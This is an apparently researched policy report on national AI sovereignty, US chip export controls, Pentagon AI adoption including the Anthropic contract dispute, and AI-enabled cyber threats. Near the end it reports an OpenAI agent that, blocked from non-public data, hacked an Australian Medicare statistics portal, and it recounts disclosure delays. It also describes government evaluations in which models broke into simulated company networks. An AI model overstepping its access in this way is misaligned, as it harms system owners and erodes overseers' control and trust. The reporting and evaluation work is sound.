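**Domestic champions** are popular with ministers, but they need a lot of money and may not stay domestic. DeepMind began in London and now belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has £500 million to invest in British firms. France's Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, was reportedly seeking several times that amount in one funding round, and its models still trail American ones. The British unit is therefore more likely to succeed if it backs firms that make one hard-to-replace product, like the Dutch company ASML, whose machines are needed by makers of advanced chips everywhere. Britain could also attach conditions to its investments, such as a right to block a foreign takeover.

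Most of the British government's £1.1 billion hardware plan, £750 million, is for a national supercomputer planned for 2030. The remaining £350 million could pay for chip design and specialised components, but it is far too little for a factory that makes the most advanced chips. The supercomputer will give British researchers more control over who uses it and for what, but it will not make the country less dependent on foreign chips unless it runs on British ones.

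The sovereignty measures in the fourth pillar of Canada's strategy follow its "build-partner-buy" rule. Its 80 per cent subsidy for customers of "sovereign" cloud providers reduces the risk that a foreign owner will cut them off, but the providers still need foreign chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70 per cent of national AI projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. Building a national data centre often just moves the dependence to another layer, such as chips. For each data centre it supports, the Canadian government should publish which foreign companies could stop it working, and how quickly.

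**Open-weight models** are the cheapest protection against an event like the one in June, but they still need suitable machines to run on. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, which would cost $3.2 million at the $50,000 each assumed earlier for a public cluster. Accelerators for a hundred copies, perhaps enough for a government's most important work, would cost $320 million.

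Future open-weight models may also be harder to get. In July the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese ones, and companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta publicly defended open models. China could stop its companies from publishing their best models. A government should therefore store copies of the weights on its own machines while they are still available, and practise switching to those models.

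Stockpiling AI chips makes sense only if somebody uses them. If chips last five years, 10,000 of them bought at $50,000 each would lose about $100 million in value every year in a warehouse. A government would do better to put extra chips in public research clusters and reserve the right to take them over in an emergency.

**Pooled capacity** lets smaller countries share a machine that none could afford alone. After the June order, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The members would need to agree in advance whose hospitals and cyber defenders come first when capacity runs short. A pool that uses American chips would still depend on Washington.

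Only the foreign government can provide **guaranteed access**, because a company cannot promise to disobey its own country's laws. A useful agreement would state the grounds for restricting a model, require notice, and exempt allied governments and essential services. Private contracts can still help with price rises, retired products and moving data to another supplier. Running licensed American weights on domestic machines would prevent a sudden technical cut-off but might not remove the legal risk, because the June order also covered transfers within a foreign country.

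Britain or Canada should first store and test an open-weight model, because this is cheap and could be done within months. Negotiating guarantees also costs little and can start at the same time. Backing a domestic champion is a risky industrial policy, and ministers should judge it mainly by whether the company could succeed as a business.

### How chip export controls work

The leading country must decide what to withhold from its rivals. In the United States, whether a company needs a licence to export a chip depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going and who will use it. Officials refuse almost every application under a "presumption of denial", but under "case-by-case review" they may approve those that meet certain conditions.

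The rules measure a chip's power mainly by its total processing performance, which is how many trillion operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The newer B200 scores about 36,000.

Accounts differ on whether Washington has relaxed its controls since 2025. The Commerce Department's own documents show that it has relaxed some and tightened others:

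| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **May 2025** | The department announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most countries and controlled some model weights | Looser on paper, though nobody had enforced the rule |
| **January 2026** | Officials began to consider sales of H200-class chips to China case by case | Looser |
| **November 2026** | The department restricted chip exports to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, and to five more countries | Tighter |

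The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the January change. It covers chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200 but not the B200. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen its own customers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. Nvidia would need to have shipped six million H200s to American customers to send China the three million in the Council on Foreign Relations' estimate. The government also wanted a 25 per cent fee on the sales, according to JD Supra.

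This change may have had little effect so far. Even before the rule appeared, David Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*), and Nvidia later paused its official exports.

The November rule deals with a gap in the older controls, which let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not import. According to the official summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to supply an overseas data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. The requirement therefore depends on where the customers are based, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule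 as covering data centres located in the embargoed countries. Recommendation systems run by online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

The rule, which took effect on 19 November, also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. As of December 2026, Chinese companies may in principle buy chips up to about the H200's level with a licence, but they face stricter limits on renting better ones abroad.

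### Do the controls work?

Supporters of chip controls want to gain time. The amount depends on how far the controls reduce a rival's computing power and how fast that power is growing:

time gained in years = ln(reduction) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

If a rival's computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, the recent world rate, controls that halve it at any given time would make the rival reach each amount of computing power about seven months late (ln 2 ÷ ln 3.3 = 0.58 years, where ln is the natural logarithm). If better methods also halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI every eight months, the delay in reaching that level falls to under four months.

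The delay would be longer if controls also slowed the rival's growth. That possibility is currently the best argument for controls, because Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. Controls probably explain part of the gap between Chinese and American models, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

Opponents of export controls point first to lost sales, arguing that exports pay for research and keep foreign developers using American software. Kessler made a similar argument in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, saying that controlled sales of the H200 to China would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

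They also argue that controls push China to make its own chips. Huawei has gained customers since Nvidia's withdrawal, but the Chinese government was already committed to self-reliance, and its reported rejection of the H200 suggests that more American sales would not have changed that. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the stronger objection that better algorithms, smuggling and weak enforcement have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent bottleneck. It recommends combining chip controls with limits on other parts of the AI stack. Enforcement does look weak. S&P Global reported that, by July, the bureau had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

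On balance, controls on the most advanced chips seem worth keeping while China cannot make many of its own. The American advantage will shrink, so the United States should decide now what would make it reconsider the controls, such as Huawei reaching a quarter of Nvidia's output. Otherwise, American companies could lose sales because of controls that are no longer useful.

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) raise a different objection, that the controls rest on a mistaken belief that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on how much computing power went into it. Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on processors roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Someone in China has also assembled a set of images for training a system to recognise radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers, a task that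 requires good data more than advanced chips.

Gupta and Reddie are right that chip controls will not stop weapons like these. They also make a good point that officials could easily change the limits when commercial interests changed, because the officials had never defined the harm they wanted to prevent. Gupta and Reddie propose regular tests of what systems can do in military use, covering data and algorithms as well as computing power.

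Chip controls may still be useful despite these examples. General-purpose models benefit from large amounts of computing power, and in July the best American ones were well ahead of Kimi K3 at hacking. Controls may delay the hacking threat from such models while doing nothing about a small targeting system. A government should therefore say which threats its chip controls address and use other measures for the rest. For a targeting system, these might include protecting sensitive images or changing how ships conceal themselves.

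### Asking allies to depend on American AI

The United States restricts some exports but is also trying to sell more AI to friendly countries. President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, and the government supports the packages it selects with financing and diplomacy. The packages give buyers a system whose parts work together and make them less likely to choose Chinese technology.

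Pax Silica is an American-led alliance for securing the supply of chips and other advanced technology. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, and India joined in February 2026, according to Nolan. Members can offer skills, factories and materials that the United States lacks, which gives them some bargaining power. How much depends on how hard their contributions would be to replace.

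Both efforts rely on trust, and the June order damaged it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that if Washington uses such power alone, it may gain more leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that some countries may turn to Chinese AI instead. Chinese open-weight models already have an advantage here, because nobody can switch off a copy that a customer runs on its own machines.

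The November rule exempts companies with American headquarters or parents from the new licences in the five added countries if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get advanced chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor. The exemption makes smuggling easier to police but leaves Malaysia more dependent on American companies.

The US government tries to avoid this kind of dependence itself, and its allies have good reason to do the same. In a June 2026 memorandum cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, the president told national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems.

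Washington could make its offer more credible by publishing the grounds on which it would restrict a model and giving allied governments advance notice. It could also require developers to build systems that can block one group of users without cutting off everyone else. The history of satellite navigation suggests these steps may not be enough. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny it in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance with the United States, Europe paid for its own system, Galileo.

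A country considering an American package should ask for these guarantees before it signs, when it has the most bargaining power. If Washington refuses, the buyer should treat losing access as more likely and spend more on alternatives.

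## Bringing AI into defence

Allies want Washington to promise not to switch off the AI they depend on, and the American armed forces want much the same promise from American companies. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency (NSA) official, describes the United States as a major customer for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

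A defence ministry adopting AI has to choose missions, obtain data and computing power, buy models, test them and put them into service. It then has to train users, monitor the models and withdraw any that fail. In 2026 the US government issued two directives that cover all these steps.

### The January strategy

On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the first directive, an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" military and set up seven projects to create one. Each project has a single leader, who reports every month and had six months to arrange a first demonstration by its future users.

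| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| **Swarm Forge** | Elite units and technology companies look for new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| **Agent Network** | AI agents help to plan campaigns and manage battles, up to the attack on a target |
| **Ender's Foundry** | Better simulations of war against opponents that use AI |
| **Open Arsenal** | Turning technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
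| **Project Grant** | Replacing fixed deterrence with "dynamic pressure", which Hegseth does not explain further |
| **GenAI.mil** | Leading AI models for all three million military and civilian staff |
| **Enterprise Agents** | A standard method for building agents that do administrative work |

The strategy also changes how the department buys and approves AI. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth listed testing, certification and security approval among the possible barriers, so the board could set aside many of the department's own safety checks. Officials had 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services, which stops a company from forbidding uses that the law permits.

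Hegseth justifies all this by saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its makers and users intend. The strategy doesn't estimate either risk. Hegseth applies the same judgement to software that summarises documents, where it is easy to defend, and to software that helps to select targets, where it is much harder.

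### NSPM-11

President Trump signed the second directive on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces, and has four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** agencies must identify missions where AI would help and remove unnecessary obstacles.
- **Adaptation:** they should normally adapt commercial or open-source products, and build their own only where security or the mission requires it.
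- **Assurance:** systems must be reliable and controllable, and no company may be able to disable, degrade or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval.
- **Accountability:** commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible for lawful use, including the protection of Americans' privacy.

Agencies also had 120 days to change their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt the newest models from several companies. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but can grant waivers of up to a year.

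Observers disagree about whether this is a step towards caution. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) says it is, and attributes the change partly to evidence that advanced models had got round their guardrails. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, calls the language on civil liberties lip service. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under President Biden, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but asks whether anyone will trust this White House to carry it out. His reading seems the most accurate, because most of the safeguards depend on rules that officials still had to write.

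Many of those rules were due by 3 September, including a new directive on autonomous weapons, a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and a plan for secure computing. Standard testing methods and a training curriculum were due by 3 October. There is little public evidence that agencies met these deadlines, though some of the documents may be classified. As of early December, no new version of the weapons directive appeared to be public.

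The department has made visible progress in using several suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. It does not appear to have published how often new models arrive within 30 days. It could publish this without revealing anything about operations, and Congress would then know whether the 30-day target was realistic.

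### Choosing missions and finding data

A good first mission for AI has plenty of data, answers that staff can check, and errors that do little lasting harm. Predicting when an aircraft engine will need repairs fits this description well, unlike selecting targets. The main obstacle at this step is usually organisational. The US Army tends to buy AI through offices that are each responsible for a type of vehicle or aircraft, so several offices may develop similar targeting aids that do not work together. Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, describes this problem in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*.

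Rushing to adopt AI can distort the choice of missions it is used for. Hegseth ordered a budget review of any exercise that does not use AI meaningfully, and wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects their missions. Commanders therefore have a reason to add AI to exercises that do not need it. Funding based on usage will also tend to favour tools people use every day, such as those that draft emails, over tools they rarely need, such as those that detect submarines.

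The January strategy gave the services 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data, and officials who refuse a request from the department's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. Courtney thinks these rules make data easier to find but not necessarily easier to use. An Army team cannot do much with a Navy sonar model until it retrains the model on Army data, and the two services may label and store their data differently. If the team doesn't reconcile these differences, it may train the model on mislabelled examples. Large shared collections of data are also more attractive to spies.

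Secure computing power takes longer to obtain. NSPM-11 calls for a plan to build specially protected data centres, along with a test range for national security uses, but both depend on money from Congress.

### Buying models, and the dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, contract terms became the biggest obstacle to buying AI models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

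By January 2026 Anthropic allowed the department to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

Talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil broke down over the two limits. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise the department would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. The court noted that the department was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to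 stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The Justice Department later described a narrower ban in court, saying that contractors could still use Claude for work outside Hegseth's department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley.

Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

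The government replied that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. According to Lawfare's summary, it also said it distrusted the company and feared that undisclosed guardrails in Claude could endanger troops and civilians. The veto argument is good, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But it supports buying from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easier. The fear of hidden guardrails could justify a ban if the government had evidence of them.

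Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. Officials had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the department had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose its own suppliers.

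On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised tasks. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

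The government has won in practice so far, but on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

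Neither court has settled who should decide what military AI may do. Nguyen wants Congress to write the limits into law. Such a law would bind the department whichever supplier it used and give companies less reason to put their own limits into contracts. Other governments could avoid a similar dispute by agreeing on permitted uses before staff come to rely on a model.

### Testing

Security approval usually takes longer than Hegseth's 30-day target allows. Officials must authorise software before it can run on a military network, and Courtney finds that this routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services studied. The Army may need a separate approval for each setting, so a system cleared for an office network may need another assessment before soldiers can use it in the field.

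The services also repeat each other's work. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force-approved AI system for predicting engine faults to ships' turbines, its testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results. The Barrier Removal Board can speed up individual cases, but Courtney would prefer a permanent route with several levels of certification, which would save time without lowering the standard.

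Some testing is slow for statistical reasons, which no board can waive. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough successes in a row to reduce that chance to 5 per cent, which takes about 3/p trials. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the supplier replaces the model every month, testers must run 100 trials a day to finish within 30 days.

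A computer can run 3,000 trials of a chatbot overnight, but each realistic trial of a drone that must tell a tank from a school bus in fog needs people, vehicles and suitable weather. The trials must also resemble real use, and the department's manual requires testers to use data that the contractor did not use to train the model. A system tested on its training data can pass because it has memorised the answers.

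While the Barrier Removal Board can waive some requirements, Congress has added new ones. The defence law of December 2025 gave the department 180 days to write a policy on threats such as tampering with models, and required a team to set standards for assessing them. The board cannot waive these duties because they are set in statute.

### Fielding autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012 and last had a major update in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires specified senior officials to review such weapons, with some exceptions, but does not ban them. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon said that a human operator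 "has always been in the loop". The directive is looser, since a commander could exercise judgement by choosing an area and a type of target and letting the weapon pick individual targets.

The revision also has to define what counts as a weapon. Software can combine sensor reports, recommend a target and suggest when to strike, while a person fires an ordinary missile. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating that software as a weapon system in its own right. This seems right, because an error in the software can kill the wrong people even if the missile works. If the software didn't count as a weapon system, a military could adopt the most consequential AI without the review that a new drone would get.

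Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in June that a 90-day revision might not leave time to analyse the risks to American troops. He worried about friendly fire, and about enemies provoking accidents involving hastily fielded systems so that host countries would withdraw American basing rights. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that outsiders can't easily judge how well the present rule works, because the department has disclosed little about which weapons went through the review.

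Meanwhile the department has reorganised quickly. It created a single manager for uncrewed systems in July (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*), and Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Two months later an internal memo set deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The department thus appears to be building the organisation that will use these weapons before publishing the new rules for them.

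### Training users, monitoring and withdrawal

People who work with an automated system tend to accept its suggestions even when other evidence shows they are wrong, a tendency called automation bias. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Requiring a person to approve each strike therefore offers less protection than it appears to.

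Speed can make the problem worse, as an invented example shows. Software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50, or 5 per cent, are wrong. Reviewers with time to check reject 80 per cent of the wrong ones, so 10 get through. A faster version recommends 3,000 targets with the same error rate, and hurried reviewers reject only 20 per cent of the 150 wrong ones. That lets 120 through, 12 times as many as before, although the number of recommendations has only tripled.

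Training helps if it includes practice with wrong recommendations, so that users learn how the system fails. The curriculum in NSPM-11 must cover AI's limitations as well as its uses. But a department can give a chatbot to three million people much faster than it can train them, and time in exercises is scarce.

The department must also do most of its own monitoring. The version of Claude it used recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores. This protects military secrets, but the people who know the model best may never hear about its mistakes. Staff with security clearance could report serious failures to the developer, which would solve part of the problem.

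Withdrawing a model is harder than it looks. On 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion. That period ended in early September, but the removal was apparently still going on when the court ruled later that month. The lawsuits may have slowed it. Hegseth's strategy sensibly requires systems to have standard connections, so that staff can replace one part without rebuilding the rest.

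### China and Britain

Less is known about how China's armed forces use AI, because they publish no equivalent of the American court records. Their general aim is clear from China's 2019 defence white paper, which described war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms.

Purchasing records give some firmer evidence. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 2,800 AI-related Chinese military contracts from 2023 and 2024 and found many younger private companies and universities among the suppliers. China's military therefore depends on civilian firms too, although the Chinese state has far more power over them. The contracts show what the military wants to buy but not whether it works. The president says in NSPM-11 that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight, but cites no evidence. China has agreed with the United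 States that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

China also lacks recent experience of war, having last fought a major one in 1979. The United States has two decades of combat data, which Hegseth's strategy describes as an advantage that no other military can copy. The data should help the United States train and test its systems, though data from Iraq and Afghanistan may be a poor guide to a naval war in the Pacific.

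Britain has focused more on rules. The Ministry of Defence followed its 2022 Defence AI Strategy with a 2024 directive that makes named senior people responsible for the risks of AI projects. It has been slower to put AI into use. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee criticised the gap between the ministry's rhetoric on AI and its actions. Later that year ministers promised more than £1 billion, partly for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027.

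British forces also face a risk that American forces do not. The June order on Anthropic's models made no exception for allied armed forces, so a British unit that relied on either model would have lost access overnight.

### Does faster adoption bring an advantage?

Speed matters most for tasks where each new model can do something the last one could not, such as attacking and defending computer networks. Chinese models were only about six to eight months behind American ones in early 2026, so a unit that waits six months for approval to use a new model could lose nearly all the American lead. A 30-day wait would preserve most of it. China's armed forces presumably have approval delays too, so the real loss may be smaller.

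The evidence that newer models win battles is much weaker. The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran and says that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This confirmation does not show how accurate the tools were or how they affected the fighting.

Exercises provide somewhat better evidence. CSET reported in 2024 that about 20 soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using AI-assisted software, could match the output of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If that held up in combat, targeting would require far fewer people. But output measures only speed, and the corps had spent years refining the software and its own procedures through repeated exercises, so the result supports gradual adoption more than it supports a 30-day deadline.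 Ukraine's use of very small models on modest processors also suggests that armed forces do not always need the newest model on the battlefield.

Audits support a similar explanation for the delays. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. Courtney reports that the resulting gaps persist. A faster release schedule does not fix incompatible data or duplicated tests.

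Dependence on civilian firms remains a problem even with eight suppliers. Having several vendors protects the department if one fails or refuses a contract, but they all rely on chips from the same Taiwanese manufacturer. The department has also made its own goal harder to reach by excluding Anthropic, a leading developer. Hegseth told the company in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and officials have since discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing the company's talent and technology.

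Hegseth's judgement about speed is therefore probably right for some uses and wrong for others. The armed forces could reasonably aim to have new models within 30 days for office work, for sorting intelligence that analysts then check, and for defending networks under close supervision. Software that recommends or selects targets should have no fixed deadline. It should enter service when it has passed enough realistic trials, and repeat them after each significant change to the model.

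## Protecting critical digital infrastructure and AI models

Armed forces depend on the same power lines and networks as civilians, and often on the same commercial models, so an enemy may find these shared systems easier to attack than a defended base. A strategy has to protect essential services such as hospitals and water supply, the data centres and power grid that AI runs on, and the models themselves. Each needs its own plan, because each faces different attackers and different organisations can keep them out.

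| | Main threat | Who should pay | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Essential services** | Criminals and states that use AI to find weak points | Operators, with public money for hospitals and local councils | Hours between the release of a software repair and its installation; days to restore service in a drill |
| **Data centres and the grid** | Sabotage, and faults that hit many sites at once | Developers for their own sites, all customers for shared equipment | Megawatts that would disconnect during a standard fault |
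| **Model weights and training methods** | Theft by states, criminals or staff; copying through ordinary accounts | Developers, with government help against hostile states | How far a hired team of attackers gets; what a copy costs a rival |

### How attack capability has changed

AI models have become much better at breaking into computer networks in the past year. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this on "ranges", simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a small, weakly defended range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

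AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company with sensitive research. Earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but this one had no planted flaw and followed many recommended security practices. On 1 December AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into it in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

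KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) describes several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions.

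GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this network, which shows with 95 per cent confidence that it would succeed there at least 78 per cent of the time (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). The runs are little evidence of how often it would succeed on a different network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet the NCSC's basic standards, and expects that defenders could detect such attacks.

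A second evaluator, Irregular, found a similar jump on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult tier.

Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of software flaws companies were discovering (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both could be true if criminals are mostly using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. The NCSC said the attackers were combining available hacking software with cheap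 open models and exploiting no new weaknesses.

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that attackers currently have more freedom to use AI than defenders do. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's server, but a hospital that gives an agent control of its own network could lose access to patients' records, so it has to be more careful.

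### How long defenders have

AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so if open-weight models trail by four to six months, one with similar hacking abilities would appear between mid-March and mid-May 2027. The NCSC says only that this will probably happen during 2027.

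Kimi K3 provides a rough check on that estimate. After its release in July, it finished AISI's weakly defended range about three months after Mythos Preview first did. But Mythos Preview got five steps further on average, so the real gap was probably longer than three months.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. AISI warns that its measurements of the gap cannot predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps, but the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cyber defence agency, says it is "no longer safe" to assume that attackers are many months behind (iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*). An operator that prepares for March loses very little if that proves too early.

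Few organisations can replace their main systems in four months, so the immediate work has to be simple. The NCSC gives its priorities in this order:

1. Disconnect anything from the internet that does not need to be there, and repair what remains within hours of a fix appearing.
2. Replace or remove old internet-facing systems that staff cannot scan, repair or monitor. Until then, assume that an intruder is already inside.
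3. Strengthen logins, keep tested backups and practise responding to an attack.

Disconnecting systems comes first because it is often cheap and protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. Faster repairs also help a great deal. A company that installs a fix after 12 hours instead of 14 days is exposed to a published flaw for one twenty-eighth as long.

Installing updates quickly also spreads faulty ones faster. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Operators should install each repair on a few machines first and wait an hour or two before continuing. Power stations and waterworks often cannot restart their control systems at such short notice. They need to separate those systems from office networks and keep staff who can run the plant by hand. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects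 AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026)), which is a more realistic period for making these changes.

Most operators should pay for this protection themselves, as they do for fire safety. Hospitals and local councils can't raise their prices to cover the cost, so a duty to repair systems within hours would do little for them without funding.

### The Medicare portal breach

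AI agents can also break into systems without an attacker directing them. In June 2026 OpenAI was using an agent internally to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian government body, the agent hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to 19 June, based on documents tabled in parliament. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July, based on the prime minister's remarks, but the documents are probably more reliable.

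The direct harm was small. The portal held statistics rather than patients' records, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had reached personal information. The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. But it took about three months for the prime minister's office to hear of the breach:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had documented it | 54 |
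| From then until OpenAI emailed the agency that ran the portal | 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and for sending the notice to a general government mailbox (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). According to Information Age, the public uses that mailbox to report security flaws. That makes the choice less careless than it sounded, but a company whose software has broken into a government system should also telephone officials.

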